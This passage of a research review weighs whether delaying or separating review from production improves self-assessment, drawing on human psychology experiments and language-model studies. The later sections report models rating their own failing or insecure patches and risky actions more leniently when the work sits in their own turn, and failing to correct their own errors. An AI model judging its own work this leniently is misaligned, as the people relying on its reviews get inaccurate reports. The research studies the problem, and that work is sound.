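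In one experiment with 52 participants, those who assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while those who inspected an identical ready-made box bid 48 cents. In another, people folded a paper frog or crane and bid 23 cents for it, but strangers bid only 5 cents for the same pieces. People valued their own origami almost as highly as strangers valued origami by experienced folders (27 cents).

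A high bid could show fondness for the crane rather than a belief that it is good. To test this, Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students what the average student would bid for the crane they had just folded. Their guesses averaged 21 cents, close to their own bids of 19 cents and about four times what strangers had offered in the main experiment. These students seem to have misjudged their cranes as well as liked them, although the sample was very small.

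Finishing the object also mattered. In an experiment with 118 students, each participant bid against a partner for two small Lego sets, their own and their partner's.

| What participants did with their set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | 32 cents | 26 cents |
| Built it | 84 cents | 42 cents |
| Built it, then took it apart | 43 cents | 29 cents |

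Only the people who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own. Taking the set apart removed most of the difference, even though its 10 to 12 pieces could be reassembled in a moment. People who had to stop two steps before finishing an IKEA box bid 59 cents for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. If writing works the same way, attachment should be strongest just after a writer finishes a piece, which is when the guides tell her to put it aside.

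Norton and colleagues took the bids soon after people stopped building, so they didn't measure how long the effect lasts. They also compared average bids, which can show whether people are lenient toward their own work but not whether they have become worse at telling good work from bad.

### Persisting with what one chose

In a classic experiment on persistence, published in 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive funding research at a company with two divisions. Some students chose one division to fund, learned that it had done well or badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first. Students who had picked a division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million, compared with roughly $9 million in the other groups.

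Staw thought these students wanted to justify their first decision. That is plausible, but a generous allocation doesn't show that they overrated the division, since they may have thought a struggling business needed more money. Similarly, a writer who spends another month on a failing chapter may see its faults clearly.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical review, disputes how often such persistence is a mistake. It argues that apparent errors about sunk costs, the money or effort people have already spent and can't get back, often aren't errors. It also argues that the convincing examples typically come from organisations, where competition is a likelier cause than psychology. Staw's experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people review their own work.

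### Defending what one argued

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) came much closer to testing how people review their own work. The researchers tricked people into judging their own arguments as if a stranger had written them.

In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems online, choosing among five answers and explaining each choice. Immediately afterwards, they saw each problem again, along with their earlier answer and an answer and argument supposedly from someone else. They could switch to the other answer. On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's, and told her that she had given a different answer. That answer was the correct one if she had been wrong, or the most common wrong one if she had been right.

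When the experimenters described the trick at the end, 53% of people said they had noticed it. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 174 people, and 46% said they had noticed. The table covers only those who had not noticed, and leaves out a few who chose a third answer.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
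| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |

In the second experiment, Trouche and colleagues also measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants gave a quick, instinctive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. On the problem that later involved the trick, the 86 people changed 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, so writing an argument apparently did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

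For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUROC is the average of the share of sound items a reviewer accepts and the share of faulty items she rejects. While people were writing, their AUROC was (76% + 20%) / 2, or 0.48, about the same as guessing. When they thought they were reading a stranger's argument, it was (57% + 69%) / 2, or 0.63. They became harsher and more accurate, though they also rejected 16 of their 37 sound arguments.

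Most comparisons of how people judge their own and others' work mix the effects of ownership and content. If a writer gives her own essay a higher mark than a colleague's, hers may be better, or she may understand it better. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the same person judged the same words about the same problem a few minutes apart, so differences in quality or style can't explain why someone rejected an argument she had found good enough to write. Researchers test language models for self-attribution bias in much the same way.

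The trick also made participants believe that they had given a different answer, so they may have rejected the argument because it contradicted "their" view. Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion. If so, delay may not make a writer more critical, because she will usually still agree with her essay when she rereads it a month later. Experimenters could separate ownership from disagreement by attributing an argument to a stranger without changing the answer that the participant believes she gave.

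Part of the gain in accuracy also comes from the experimental design. One of the two answers shown was always right, so people could have got 50% right by guessing. In the first experiment, accuracy among people who hadn't noticed the trick rose from 41% to 62%, and guessing alone would have produced almost half of that improvement. They still did better than chance, but they may have recognised the right answer when they saw it next to their own, without finding the flaw in their argument.

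Discover's article about the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, also suggests that the people in the main analysis may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The analysis excluded people who noticed the trick, and they tended to be those who had done well on the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of people with the right answer to the switched problem said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong answer. But only 32% of the people who said they had noticed could identify the altered problem, so the exclusions probably also removed many people who had been fooled.

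### Does investment weaken with time?

The evidence that investment fades is mostly about money. In *Payment Depreciation*, Gourville and Soman (1998) studied transactions in which people pay long before they get the benefit. Members of an athletic club who paid every six months went most often in the month they paid and less often as the months passed. They called this gradual decline in a payment's influence "payment depreciation".

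Attendance could fall for other reasons, for example because a bill reminds people that they belong to a gym. Arkes and Blumer's 1985 theatre experiment is more convincing because they gave unannounced discounts to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (Ho, Png and Reza, 2017) reports that in the first half of the season, people who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 of the five shows, while those with discounts attended 3.3. In the second half, the two groups behaved alike.

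Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern among 8,264 cars in Singapore, where government policy makes part of a new car's price impossible to recover. They estimated that an extra S$13,038 in sunk costs was associated with 86 more kilometres of driving a month, an increase of 5.6%. The extra driving declined as the cars aged, and faster for cars with higher sunk costs. But sunk costs don't always affect behaviour. Ho and colleagues cite field experiments in Zambia and Kenya in which the price people had paid for a water disinfectant or a mosquito net made no clear difference to whether they used it.

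These results concern whether people persist with something, which can change even if their opinion of it doesn't. Someone who stops going to the gym in May may still think as well of it as she did in January. Perhaps the hours a writer puts into a chapter lose their influence as a membership fee does, and after a few months she finds the chapter easier to delete. That would help her act on a negative review, but she would still have to notice that the chapter was bad.

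Memory may meanwhile have the opposite effect, making her see her earlier choices more favorably. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked people which features had belonged to which option in an earlier choice. People tended to attribute more positive features to the option they had chosen, and sometimes more negative features to the one they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice-supportive memory, and it appeared in both correct and mistaken attributions.

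Suppose a writer hesitates between two openings for an article and keeps the one with an anecdote. A month later she may remember the other as duller than it was. Rereading the article won't correct that memory, because the rejected opening isn't in it. If her memory becomes more distorted as the details fade, a delay will make her more confident in a choice that was nearly even. She can avoid this by keeping the rejected opening and comparing the two when she returns.

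The distortion seems to depend on what people believe they chose. In Henkel and Mather's *Memory attributions for choices*, some participants misremembered which option they had picked, and their memories favoured the option they thought they had chosen over their actual choice. In a second experiment, the researchers falsely told some people that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and their memories again favoured the supposed choice. So a writer could forget all her reasons for an opening and still remember it too kindly, as long as she knows she chose it.

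Arguing for a position may make attachment to it last longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only half of the reversals. Some also had to explain the views they supposedly held. Strandberg and colleagues concluded that false beliefs about one's earlier opinions, and the reasons people invent for them, can cause lasting changes in attitude. An author who spends an afternoon defending a new draft to colleagues may also be slow to give up her reasons, even if she had few of them when she wrote it.

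None of these experiments measured how people rate the same piece of their own work at different times, which would matter most here. A small change to the origami experiment would test this. The experimenters could have everyone fold several frogs, ask a random half of the folders to bid on their own frogs immediately and the other half to bid a month later, and have strangers rank the frogs. Lower bids after a month would show that the folders had become less attached, but they would have become better judges only if their bids also matched the strangers' ranking more closely.

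### Distance without waiting

People can also try to create distance by imagining it. The psychologists Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann have studied self-distancing, in which a person considers her situation as an outsider would, for example by referring to herself as "she" instead of "I". In experiments they published in 2014, people in long-term relationships imagined that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, but the difference disappeared when they took an outsider's view of their own.

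In this research, participants were scored as reasoning more "wisely" if they recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other people's perspectives, looked for a compromise and allowed that things might change. These habits are useful for a reviewer, but they are not the same as finding faults. A writer who asks "What would she say about this chapter if a colleague had sent it?" may become more willing to hear criticism without finding any more errors. She also knows that she is pretending, whereas the participants who rejected their own arguments believed that somebody else had written them.

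The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed a more general effect of distance. According to their construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, involve other people or are unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but by the day before she is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

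Hundreds of published experiments test this theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. But when other researchers reanalysed the same data in 2024 and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to nearly zero. Calderon and colleagues then tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose whether to describe everyday actions by their purpose or their method, such as describing "making a list" as "getting organised" or "writing things down". The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

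| Kind of distance | Original experiment | Replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Other people | no direct original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The effect of time, the one most relevant to delay, was in the predicted direction but tiny. With a difference of 0.92, a random person from the distant group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the near group about 74% of the time. With a difference of 0.08, this would happen about 52% of the time. The result for other people was the opposite of the prediction, apparently because the abstract and concrete descriptions also differed in how pleasant they sounded, and it disappeared when Calderon and colleagues corrected for this.

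Defenders of the theory say the replication was flawed. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary, objects that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which showed an effect of time.

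Poor attention and bad translations would shrink a real effect, but they can't easily explain the results in SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a psychology conference talk. It reports on replications of 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory, with 2.5 times as many participants, 6,513 in all. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate. Time may still affect how abstractly people think, but the effect is probably too small to justify putting an essay aside for a week.

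Thinking more abstractly might not help a reviewer anyway. According to the theory, distance draws attention to the whole rather than the parts. This could help a writer notice that a chapter has no conclusion or answers an irrelevant question, but it could also make her worse at spotting "form" for "from" or a misplaced decimal point. Also, the replication asked people about actions they could only imagine, while a reviewer has the text in front of her, with all its details.

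A writer who wants a more abstract view of her draft can probably get it by deliberately trying to think abstractly. When Calderon's group tested their questionnaire beforehand, they directly asked people to imagine events more abstractly or more concretely, and the answers changed as intended. So she could read the draft once to ask what each section is for and again to check each line, all in the same afternoon.

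### From fading investment to a better review

The case for delay based on investment is a short argument:

1. Investment biases people's reviews of their own work.
2. Investment fades with time.
3. So a delayed review is less biased.

The bids for origami and the rejected arguments directly support the first premise, even if disagreement explains some of the rejections. The second premise is directly supported only for money already spent. The argument therefore uses "investment" in two senses. Sunk costs matter less over time, but they mainly affect whether people keep using something. People's belief that work is their own affects how critically they judge it, and a writer still believes the work is theirs after a few weeks.

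These experiments do not directly support the conclusion, since none of them compared immediate and delayed reviews of the same work. The conclusion would follow more easily if a delay made people forget that they had written something. A teacher could forget writing one of her thousands of comments on homework, but she would hardly forget writing her own thesis.

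## What could take the place of a delay in a language model

A person who puts work aside forgets some of it, rests, and may learn something that helps her review it. Sometimes she returns with an answer she couldn't find before, an effect psychologists call incubation. A language model gets none of these benefits by waiting, so a designer who wants them has to get them in another way. The right substitute depends on what makes a delay useful to people.

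### Taking a break from an unsolved problem

In a typical incubation experiment, some people work on a problem without stopping, while others stop partway through, do something else and then return to it. Both groups spend the same total time on the problem, so the break doesn't give anyone extra working time. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of 117 studies and found that breaks helped. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) gives the average benefit across those studies as 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a random person who took a break would do better than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time.

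*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis covering only creative tasks, found an average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations across 52 studies. Sio and Ormerod's review found that demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit, but Liu and colleagues found no clear difference between more and less demanding activities.

One explanation is that a break lets wrong approaches fade. Gilhooly describes a 1991 experiment by Smith and Blankenship, who gave people word problems with misleading cues. After a break, people were more likely to solve a problem if they had forgotten its cue, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. Other psychologists later gave anagrams and word puzzles to a large group of people online and found that breaks helped only those who had received misleading clues.

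Gilhooly doubts that forgetting is the whole explanation, because breaks also help when they come straight after the instructions, before anyone has had time to go wrong. On this view, the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously during the break. *The Past and Future of Research on So-Called Incubation Effects* (2024) rejects this and attributes the benefit to forgetting the dominant responses that block better ones. Both processes could help a writer who has spent hours on a draft, but only forgetting has an obvious counterpart in a language model.

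*Old Problems in New Contexts* (Smith and Beda, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating time from context. Students tried puzzles such as finding a word that goes with "luck", "belly" and "pie" (the answer is "pot"). Beforehand, they had learned to associate a photograph of a place with misleading words, in this case "fortune", "fat" and "chart". They first tried the puzzle with that photograph in the background, then tried again either within seconds or two to three minutes later, with either the same photograph or a new one.

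In both experiments, with 146 and 120 students, participants solved more of the puzzles they had first failed to solve if they tried again after the longer delay. A new photograph helped further after that delay, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but made no reliable difference when they tried again at once. The evidence that a new photograph helps more after a delay is fairly weak, because the difference was statistically significant only when Smith and Beda combined the two experiments (p = .045). They suggest that time itself changes a person's mental context, and that a new photograph alone is too weak to do so.

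### Solving a problem and checking a solution

These experiments counted newly solved problems, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether an existing solution is right. Someone stuck on a puzzle also knows it, but a writer who has approved a faulty paragraph thinks it is finished. Smith and Beda note that most theories of incubation require people to have reached an impasse first.

A writer may therefore come back from a walk with a better opening for her article without having become a better judge of the old one. The evidence on incubation has little to do with spotting a misplaced decimal point, but it is more relevant when checking requires solving a problem. Someone reviewing her own mathematical proof, for example, may have to think of a counterexample to find the flaw, and she could get stuck on the same idea that misled her when she wrote it.

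### Why waiting has no effect on a model

A language model writes a review one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Call the context c and the tokens of the review w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The probability that the model produces a particular review is

P(review) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from its weights and the text so far. The time since the model produced the work is not an input. With the same weights, context and settings, the model therefore has the same distribution of possible reviews after a second as after a year.

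Two reviews of the same context can still differ, because the software usually picks each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of mentioning a certain bug in a given context. If someone submits that context twice, independently, there is a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) that at least one review mentions the bug, whether the second submission comes a minute or a month after the first. The improvement comes from the extra review, which may also add false alarms.

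In practice, a later review may differ because the company has replaced the model with a newer one, the software has inserted a new date, or a web search has returned newer pages. These changes could improve the review, as new knowledge does for a person, but a designer could make any of them without waiting if the new model or information already existed.

Shortening the conversation can partly take the place of rest for a model. Song cites tests of 18 models in which performance fell as the input grew longer, and says that sessions in which people produce work with a model routinely exceed 50,000 tokens, while a separate review typically needs 5,000 or fewer. A model may therefore do worse at the end of a long conversation, much like a tired person. A delay alone would not help, because the conversation would stay the same length.

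### Ways to separate the reviewer from the producer

A designer can change the context, the weights or both. The table lists the main options.

| Option | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in the same conversation | Nothing | Everything, plus any earlier review |
| Move the work from an assistant turn to a user turn | The label that marks the work as the model's own | The wording of the work, and any other text that the designer keeps |
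| Summarise the earlier conversation | Most of its exact wording and detail | The gist, often including decisions and verdicts |
| Start a fresh session | The request, discussion, reasoning and label | The work and the model's weights |
| Use a model with other weights | Errors and preferences peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models share, and the old context if the designer passes it on |

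Suppose a user asks a model for a program that sorts invoices by date, and the model wrongly assumes in its reasoning that every invoice has one. If the user asks for a review in the same conversation, that reasoning may still be in the context and make the assumption look settled. Moving the program to a user turn makes it look like someone else wrote it, but the assumption remains if the reasoning is kept too.

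A summary that contains only "wrote the sorting program and confirmed that it works" could be worse than the full conversation in one respect, because it gives the reviewer the verdict without the reasoning that would have let the reviewer find the mistake. A good summary could keep the company's date format and leave out the verdict.

Anthropic found a similar difference between summaries and fresh starts when building agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish work too early when it judged that its context was nearly full. Summarising the conversation didn't solve this, so the developers cleared the context and gave a new agent a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The problem concerned completing tasks rather than judging them, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing it, but the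 case suggests that a shortened history can preserve behaviour that a clean start removes.

In a fresh session, the reviewer sees only the program, so it may check what happens when an invoice has no date. But it also has no information about how the company writes dates. If it assumes the month comes first, it will report correct code as a bug. Song also tested an intermediate option, giving the reviewer the original request and the work but not the rest of the conversation.

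The work can also contain traces of how it was produced. If the program contains the comment "all invoices have dates", a new session or a different model will receive that false assumption along with the code.

Memory that persists between sessions can bring back even more of the earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a log of everything that happened, stores it outside the model's context, and lets an agent fetch parts of it later. The log helps an agent continue a long task, but a reviewer that reads it before judging the work can recover the reasoning the designer meant to exclude. To know how separate a review was, one has to check what text the model received.

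### How well the options match human distance

Removing the original request and reasoning is the closest match to forgetting what one meant. A reviewer in a fresh session has to work out from the page what the program is for. But because it has the same weights, it may fill a gap the same way as before, much as the technician would still know what "the usual level" meant.

A fresh session can reduce anchoring more than a delay can. Random prices still influenced students' offers after eight weeks, but a model in a fresh session doesn't see an earlier verdict unless a summary, a saved note or the work itself repeats it. Asking again in the same conversation keeps the first review in the model's context while it writes the second.

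The comparison between people and models is weaker for familiarity. A person who knows her text may skip words and miss that "form" should be "from", whereas a model receives every token. The model may still give too little weight to a token that matters, but that isn't the same as skipping it. A fresh session removes the conversation that produced the text but doesn't change the weights that made its wording probable, so the text can remain predictable to the model.

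It is uncertain whether a language model has anything like a person's investment in their own work. Moving the model's work into a user turn removes a sign that the model wrote it, and experiments can measure whether the model then judges the work less leniently. They can't settle whether a model can be attached to anything. The closest human parallel is the experiment in which people judged their own arguments presented as a stranger's.

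Using other weights resembles asking another person. One can divide a model's error roughly as the casino researchers divided people's:

error = error from the weights + error from the context + random variation

Averaging several reviews of the same context reduces only the random variation. A fresh session can also change the error from the context. Using another model can change some of the error from the weights, but two models that learned the same false claim will still make the same error. These three sources of error can interact, for example when a misleading request affects one model more than another.

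People also forget more gradually. A person loses the exact wording before she loses the gist, while a fresh session removes the conversation's wording, gist and purpose all at once. The closest human equivalent would be a writer who lost every memory of producing an essay but kept all her knowledge and habits, including mistaken beliefs such as that "accomodate" is the correct spelling.

A designer can, however, choose which information to give back to the model. The model could review the program without the conversation, record its findings, and only then receive the original request to check whether the program does what the user asked. This resembles the technician's separate sheet, except that the designer can withhold the conversation immediately instead of waiting for memory to fade.

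### The argument by analogy

The case for separating a model's review from its production often rests on a comparison with people. It has four premises:

1. A delay improves people's reviews of their own work.
2. It does so by removing traces of production, such as remembered intentions and earlier verdicts.
3. Separation removes the matching traces from a language model.
4. The reviewer loses little of value along with them.

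From these it is supposed to follow that separation improves a model's review of its own work.

The evidence that delay improves people's reviews is weaker than the popularity of the advice suggests. Proofreading experiments have had mixed results, and delay most clearly improves people's predictions about their own memory. Experiments on misleading clues give some support to the claim that removing traces causes the improvement, but they tested problem solving, not reviewing. Rest, new information and averaging can also produce a gain.

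Whether separation removes the matching traces depends on the option. A strict fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but it leaves the weights and whatever traces the work contains. Losing the conversation matters very little when the reviewer checks spelling, but a great deal when it checks a program against a customer's requirements.

The argument also assumes that production traces harm a model's judgement as they harm a person's. Removing a remark from the context helps only if the remark was misleading the reviewer, and some remarks contain information the reviewer needs. Separation could also help models even if delay did nothing for people, perhaps because models use shorter contexts more easily. The analogy with people is a good source of hypotheses, but only experiments on models can show whether separation works.

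### Whether a fresh session is a form of incubation

Song calls it a "category error" to treat fresh-session review as a model's version of incubation. In Song's view, incubation in people involves rest or unconscious processing, while a fresh session works by removing information that anchors the model. Song is right that a model does not rest or think between sessions, and that the length of the gap doesn't matter.

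Incubation may also work by removing misleading information, as a fresh session does, so the contrast with people is too sharp. *The Past and Future of Research on So-Called Incubation Effects* lists changes of context, along with delay, among the ways people can forget a blocking idea. In the photograph experiments, a new background helped even though the delay was the same for both groups of puzzles. A better reason to distinguish incubation from a fresh-session review is that incubation concerns finding a solution, whereas the review checks one.

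Song also reasons that if incubation explained the benefit, a delay within the same session should help. In the experiment, reviewing the work twice in the same conversation was no better than reviewing it once. Song takes this as evidence that the benefit comes from removing information rather than from the passage of time.

The repeated-review condition can't show what a delay would do because it contained no delay. The model made its second review with the full history and its first review in the context, so comparing it with a single review tests the effect of repeating a review with the earlier one visible. Similarly, a person who proofreads an essay twice in one evening and finds nothing new the second time hasn't learned whether she would have found more by waiting a week.

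To test delay, an experimenter would have to keep the context the same and vary only the time before the second review. Delay would have no effect on a model with unchanged weights and settings, because both reviews would come from the same distribution. The experiment is worth running on people, preferably with changes of context and delay assigned separately, as Smith and Beda did for puzzles. Experiments on models can leave out the delay and vary the label, the conversation and the weights one at a time.

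## How a model judges work that stands in its own turn

To get people to judge their own arguments as if they were a stranger's, the psychologists had to deceive them, but with a language model an experimenter only has to copy the work from the assistant turn into a user turn.

### One patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tried this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their clearest test used problems from SWE-bench, a collection of issues from real software projects. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of faulty attempts. A model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) for each problem and rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests showed whether the patch worked.

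The table shows how well GPT-5 rated its own patches in three settings. A pair consists of one working and one failing patch.

| Where the patch stood | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| User turn, new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging code by reading it, so the failing patches were probably easy to recognise. When the patches stood in its own turn, GPT-5 could still tell most failing patches from passing ones, but it ranked eight to eleven times as many pairs wrongly.

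GPT-5's ratings rose most for the patches that failed, so it did not simply become more lenient. The scale may explain part of this, because a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Either way, the ratings became less useful for telling good patches from bad ones.

The models also became more lenient when they rated the security of code or the risk of an action. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Some risk ratings fell from 9 or 10 out of 10 to 0, while large swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

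### Whose patch it is, and whose the prompt says it is

In another test, the insecure patches stayed in a user turn and only the stated author changed. The author was given as the model itself, given as another model, or left out. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Telling a model "you wrote this" therefore had much less effect than putting the patch in its own turn.

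Who actually wrote the patch also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the positions that had made GPT-5 lenient, its AUROC was still 0.99. Comparisons across many pairs of models showed the same pattern, and the increases were largest when a model rated its own patch. In tests with essays and questions from other sources, the bias was weaker and less consistent.

This makes the problem easy to miss. A company might test its coding assistant as a reviewer on a fixed set of patches by other programmers, measure an AUROC of 0.99, and then have the assistant review patches it wrote itself, where the AUROC is 0.89.

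Moving a patch to a new conversation also removes the earlier conversation, so the drop from 0.99 may not be due to the change of turn alone. The results for other models' patches make a general effect of the prompt format unlikely, since a badly worded prompt should have distorted those ratings too.

### Errors planted in the model's turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared the two turns more strictly by planting the errors. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. In one version, the user's turn contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer is in the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. Tsui then checked whether the model reached the right answer.

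The measure compares the two success rates:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's turn)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's turn and 28.4% of the same errors in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80, or 64.5%. The average blind spot was also 64.5% for 14 open models that answer without first writing out long reasoning. The table gives their average success rates on three sets of errors and the effect of adding "Wait" after an error in the model's turn.

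| Errors | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 in trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 in school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 in harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Because the blind spot is a ratio, a large one can involve few errors. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of the errors in the user's turn and 2.0% of those in its own, which is a blind spot of 89% but a difference of only about 16 errors in 100. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's turn and 42.7% of those in its own, which is a smaller blind spot of 57% but a larger difference of 57 errors in 100.

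The result for Sonnet 4 also shows that lack of knowledge isn't the problem, since the model can do the sums well enough to correct nearly every trivial error in the user's turn.

But neither version includes a request to check anything. A correction is a natural reply when a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same words are in the model's turn, the model is partway through an answer and would have to reverse it unprompted. The experiment therefore measures spontaneous correction, which may differ from how well a model reviews its work on request. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation, and makes no claim about authorship itself. A useful extra condition would leave the error in the model's turn, end that turn, and have the user ask whether the answer is right.

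Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the scores don't measure false alarms. A model that disputed right answers in the user's turn as readily as wrong ones would get the same score. Khullar and colleagues included working patches, so their experiment is better evidence of whether a model can tell correct work from incorrect work.

### What "Wait" and the training data reveal

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't identify the error, so the models must already have been able to find it. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All three words suggest that something is wrong, and Tsui added them only after errors. Adding them to every answer might also make a model abandon some correct ones.

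Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. Companies train models to hold conversations partly by giving them example answers, and the people who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers to ones that include a mistake and its correction. In five common collections of examples, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections generated by reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the median answers contained 30 and 170 such words.

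To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On school maths, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so they are unlikely to have supplied missing mathematical knowledge. The formula slightly exaggerates the improvement, because the model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, dropping from 65.2% to 55.6%.

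Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. One of them, Qwen3-14B, can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. It recovered from 84.3% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off.

Tsui also studied the activations of two small models, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Tsui averaged the difference between the activations for an error in the model's turn and those for the same error in the user's turn, and called the result the "conversational-role direction". Subtracting it from the activations should make an error in the model's turn look more like one from the user, without changing the text.

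In Llama 3.1 8B, this adjustment to the activations raised the share of school maths errors corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. A stronger adjustment reached 31.4%, less than half of the 65.2% corrected in the user's turn. Role therefore has a causal effect on correction, but the adjustment doesn't reproduce the whole effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works differently.

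### Errors the models had really made

Tests with planted errors overstate how much a change of turn helps. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

The difference comes mainly from selection. An experimenter can plant an error in any solution, including solutions to problems the model finds easy. A model's own uncorrected errors are mostly on problems it finds hard, because it got the others right or corrected itself along the way. Similarly, if a student can solve 90 of 100 exercises and a teacher plants an error in each solution, the student will find most of the planted errors, but her own errors are in the ten exercises she can't solve. When Tsui excluded the hardest competition problems from one source, the share of natural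 errors caught in that source's remaining problems rose from 6–10% to 10–13%.

The two figures also measure different things. The 64.5% blind spot is the share of correctable errors that go uncorrected in the model's turn, while the 4.3% to 10.8% is a share of all the errors the models left uncorrected. The blind-spot formula isn't useful for natural errors because Tsui chose ones that the models had failed to correct. The models' success rate on these errors in their own turn is zero by definition, so correcting even one in the user's turn would give a blind spot of 100%.

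Tsui treats the natural figure as a lower bound on the errors that the models were capable of catching. It doesn't measure how much the change of turn helped, because a model that tries a problem twice will sometimes get it right the second time anyway. Measuring that effect would require asking for a review in both turns and comparing the results. The samples were also fairly small, with 76 to 274 errors in each test.

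GPT-5's patches also contained natural errors, yet it rated nearly all the failing ones below the working ones when they appeared in a user turn. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the three that Tsui tested, and its task was easier in one respect, because it only had to judge whether a patch was likely to be wrong, whereas Tsui's models had to find the right answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting an error from locating it and correcting it. A change of turn might therefore help a reviewer reject bad work without helping it produce better work.

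*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that this is because stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors that remain are harder to fix. If so, planted errors will become an even poorer guide to natural ones as models improve.

### Showing a model its first answer

Neither experiment shows whether a model sticks to its answer more firmly when it can see that it gave one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it answer again. In the second prompt, the model's turn contained either its first answer or "xx". The prompt also included advice from another model and that model's accuracy, both invented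 by the researchers.

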